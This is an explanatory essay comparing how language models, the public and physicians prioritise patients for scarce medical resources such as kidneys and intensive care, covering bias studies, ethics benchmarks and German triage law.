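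A further experiment tested how models rank the traits. It used eight patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers compared 289 people's choices in all 28 possible pairs with those from 30 runs of each model. People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models did the opposite.

Several models also ranked the traits strictly, considering a second trait only when the patients were the same on the first. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the one who rarely drank. People usually preferred the younger patient, but might choose the older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. A model can therefore agree with the public about each trait separately and still choose differently when the traits conflict.

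The same thing happened in cases that researchers had designed to divide people, where most models often chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity. When one patient was better on every factor, over 90 percent of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models.

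### Coin flips and fine-tuning

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 questions with the option of flipping a coin, to test whether the models had looked decisive only because they had to pick someone. People used the coin at a fairly even rate across the pairs, but the models hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

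The researchers then fine-tuned four smaller open models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 choices from each person for training and ten for testing. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, in predicting people's choices from 58 to 77 percent, and from 45 to 66 percent when people could also flip a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same data did about as well. Fine-tuning also brought the models' preferences on drinking and dependents close to people's.

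It also taught the models to flip coins, but usually not where the person did. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A model can do badly on this test even if it matches the population perfectly. Suppose that on every pair, one person in five flips a coin, and a model does so at random at the same rate. Then 80 percent of the model's coin flips will come where the person made a choice. The result shows that the models cannot tell which individual will hesitate, but for allocating kidneys, it matters more to know which cases people find hard.

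### Patients who share the blame

Newer models often leave some decisions to chance. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, on a choice between two kidney patients. One had never harmed their health, and the other had drunk heavily, smoked or taken drugs. In an earlier study, 67.6 percent of people gave the kidney to the first patient, 3.2 percent gave it to the second, and the rest chose at random. Most models nearly always chose at random. Models with reasoning favoured the first patient 9.4 percent of the time, and those without reasoning did so 24.7 percent of the time.

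The models rated the second patient about as responsible for the harmful behaviour as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale compared with 4.42. But they rated allocating care by past behaviour as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. The models' decisions were therefore consistent with their stated values, unlike the decisions in the studies of the value–action gap.

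Models also held patients much less responsible if they had no way of knowing the risk, whereas people's ratings barely changed. The models' view is arguably more defensible.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier coin-flip result to the design of their case. Their two patients were identical apart from the behaviour, and the description ruled out any medical effect of that behaviour on the transplant. In the kidney study, a model could treat heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good. The explanation is plausible, but Hosseini and colleagues also used newer models, and no experiment has put both sets of questions to the same models. Changing "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" did not alter the result.

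### Fifty dilemmas for physicians and models

Models can be compared with physicians as well as with the public. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 American physicians on 50 clinical dilemmas, in a benchmark called ValuePrism. Some cases involve scarce organs, and others concern a single patient, such as whether to hold someone in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Two physicians confirmed that each case had two medically reasonable options. The 25 physicians answered once, and each model answered ten times.

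The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70 percent of their votes, and the median level of disagreement was equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of cases, and the few changes in its answers were no more common where physicians were divided. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99 percent of answers still recommended one option. The models' written explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides, so a patient could read a balanced discussion without learning that a doctor might well advise the opposite.

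To compare priorities across cases, Chandak and colleagues infer weights for four values from the choices. The values are autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Each option has a label for each value: +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The labels were part of the draft cases, and the physicians who reviewed the drafts revised them in 36 percent of the final cases. The researchers subtract the second option's labels from the first's and assume that

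ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option, each d is the difference in labels for one value, and each w is the weight of that value.

Suppose treating a reluctant patient promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, while sending the patient home promotes autonomy and is neutral on the rest. The differences are +1 for beneficence, −2 for autonomy and 0 for the others. If a decision-maker's weights are 1.0 for beneficence and 0.8 for autonomy, the weighted sum is 1.0 − 1.6, or −0.6, and the probability of choosing treatment is 35 percent. In practice, the choices are known and the weights are not, so a computer finds the four weights that best reproduce the choices over all 50 cases.

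A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent. For the physicians as a group, autonomy's share was 43.7 percent. The conversion exaggerates differences, since a value whose weight is only 0.3 higher than another's gets a share about three times as large. The figure therefore does not mean that autonomy decided 43.7 percent of the cases.

Eight of the 12 models were within the range of distances from the physicians' combined priorities that included 95 percent of individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of only 6 to 13 percent. The test may be too easy to pass, because each physician's profile rests on 50 single answers and chance makes the physicians look more varied than they are. A different statistical method flagged several more models.

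The labels are another weakness. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed on 59 percent of the labels. With the new labels, the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same, but only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four values. ValuePrism therefore shows which models differ from this panel more reliably than it shows how any one model ranks the values. The panel members were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and OpenAI paid for part of the research.

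*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the same four values to 208 cases of rare disease. All 11 models favoured justice most, choosing it in 57 to 70 percent of the cases where it was at stake. They usually chose the form of justice the paper calls equality, and less often priority for patients in greatest need. The paper defines equality mainly by whether a very expensive treatment takes too much of a limited budget, so the result may reflect concern about cost as much as a preference for equal sharing.

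Who made the decision also seemed to matter. OpenAI's GPT models had 5.7 times higher odds of putting autonomy first when an individual was deciding than when a committee was. But the researchers did not test the same case with different decision-makers, so some of the effect could arise because committees tend to face different problems from individuals. The study also has no human answers, so we cannot tell from it whether doctors or the public would respond differently.

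### Patients with equal need

The experiments described so far all gave the decision-maker some reason to prefer one patient. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, removed the medical reasons to see which preferences remained. In October 2025, they had a GPT-5 chat model make 30,618 choices between two patients for seven scarce services, such as a fast specialist appointment or a place in a home monitoring programme. The instructions said that both patients had the same need, prognosis and expected benefit, but their descriptions varied in eight other traits. The table shows how far some of these traits moved a patient's chance of being chosen from 50 percent.

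| Patient's trait | Compared with | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 |
| Black | White | +16.3 |
| Asian | White | +12.8 |
| Woman | Man | +6.8 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service job | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 |
| Major donor to the hospital | Not a donor | −18.0 |
| Friend of the hospital's leaders | No connection | −19.4 |
| High-status job | Hourly or service job | −19.5 |

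Hospitals have sometimes given donors and prominent people better access to care, and the model did the reverse. But unemployed patients did slightly worse than those in hourly jobs, so the model did not simply favour the worst off.

The paper also reports that being Black multiplied a patient's odds of selection by 8. Starting from an even chance, that would normally raise the selection rate to 89 percent, an increase of 39 points. The effect is only 16 points because the model strongly favoured whichever patient came first in the prompt, selecting that patient in 76.6 percent of all comparisons.

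Suppose a model chooses the first of two otherwise identical White patients with odds of 16 to 1. If the first patient is Black instead, the odds rise to 128 to 1, and the model chooses that patient 99 percent of the time. If only the second patient is Black, the odds in favour of the first fall to 2 to 1, and the model chooses the Black patient 33 percent of the time. Averaged over the two positions, the Black patient is chosen 66 percent of the time, 16 points above an even split. Race multiplies the Black patient's odds by 8 in both positions, but this adds few percentage points when the patient was already almost certain to be chosen. Percentage points are therefore a better guide to how many patients would be affected.

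The order effect also acts as a hidden rule for allocating care. If a hospital listed patients in order of arrival, the model would partly reproduce "first come, first served", which Persad and colleagues reject and Keßler and Krumpal's participants rated as rather unfair. If software shuffled the list, the effect would amount to an undeclared lottery.

The model could not declare a tie, so small preferences may have decided cases that a person would have called equal. Vohra and Ravikiran's triage audit, which allowed ties in its rankings and indicated race only by name, found no significant difference. Gandhi and Balas tested a single model and had no human participants. Their results show that the model clearly failed to treat patients equally under the conditions they set, but not whether it differs from the public or from doctors. Keßler and Krumpal did not vary race or occupation, so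 their study cannot provide that comparison.

### Public, professional or legal priorities

The argument for following the public's priorities is that anyone may one day need the last ventilator, and experts know no better than other people how much age should count. But a majority can choose rules that disregard the claims of a minority, such as old people. The public's preferences also depend on how researchers ask, since people who called a lottery unfair sometimes chose one when asked differently.

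Doctors know more about prognosis than the public, have to carry out the decision, and have written protocols for disasters with many casualties. Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald (2025), in *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark*, scored older models such as GPT-4 on 87 training cases for one such protocol, which aims to save as many lives as possible. They argue that the protocol is the right standard whatever the average person would do. Reminding GPT-4 of utilitarian ethics made it less accurate, even though utilitarianism also aims at the greatest total benefit. Telling a model to follow a general principle is therefore a poor substitute for giving it the rule itself. Where no protocol exists, the physicians in ValuePrism disagreed too often for "what doctors would do" to be a usable standard.

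The law can forbid what both groups prefer. From December 2022, a German statute on shortages of intensive care during epidemics allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival. It ruled out age, disability and frailty as criteria and barred doctors from taking a machine from one patient to give it to another. Acting on the public's 28-point preference for a 25-year-old over a 75-year-old would have been unlawful, as would disregarding who was already on the ventilator.

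In November 2025 Germany's Constitutional Court struck the rule down, ruling that it restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025). A tool with the old rule built in would now be applying a law that is no longer valid. The court did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable, and an earlier ruling still obliges lawmakers to protect disabled people when intensive care is scarce. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the regional medical association Ärztekammer Bremen welcomed the decision as a defence of doctors' freedom to choose treatment. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on common rules against discrimination.

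The law should set the limits on how scarce care is allocated, because protection against discrimination is weak if a majority can override it. Within those limits, a public body should consult citizens and clinicians, choose the principles and their weights, and publish them so that patients can challenge them. Clinicians should supply the facts about each patient. A model's own default preferences should have no role, because nobody chose them and an update can change them. Once the weights are public, a simple points system can apply them, as American organ allocation has long done, and a language model is useful mainly for finding the relevant facts in a patient's records.

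If a decision affects only one patient, that patient's priorities should normally come first. Models seem to respond only weakly to them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) added statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life to two clinical cases. Four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their advice moved on average by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale from conservative to aggressive treatment. Two cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the statements may not have called for a large change.

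### One model in place of many clinicians

When hospitals share one model, patients can't get an independent second opinion, much like applicants whose prospective employers share one. Suppose 25 hospitals each employ one of the ValuePrism physicians, who split 18 to 7 on a case. If all 25 hospitals switch to a model that gives the majority's answer, none of them applies the view held by more than a quarter of the physicians. If the model gives the minority's answer, the priorities of those seven physicians apply to every patient.

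Losing the variety among doctors matters most when the patient's own values should decide, for example between longer life and less treatment, because that variety gives patients some chance of finding a doctor who shares their priorities. Variety is harder to defend when patients compete for the same organ or bed. Two people with equal claims should not get different answers because different doctors are on duty, and a published rule that every hospital applies is fairer than 25 private ones. Using one model everywhere would be as uniform as such a rule, but patients could not read it or appeal to it.

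Chandak and colleagues found no evidence that the 12 models' priorities varied less than the physicians'. But a hospital that buys one model gets only one set of priorities, and it may not know which. Basu discusses a proposal for labels disclosing a model's default values. His results suggest that one label per model would be too crude, since GPT-5.2 recommended more aggressive treatment in the heart case than in the cancer case.

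A hospital could also consult several models. If it acted on their majority vote, every patient with the same case would again get the same answer. The hospital would preserve more of what a second opinion provides by showing the clinician and the patient where the models disagree and over which values.
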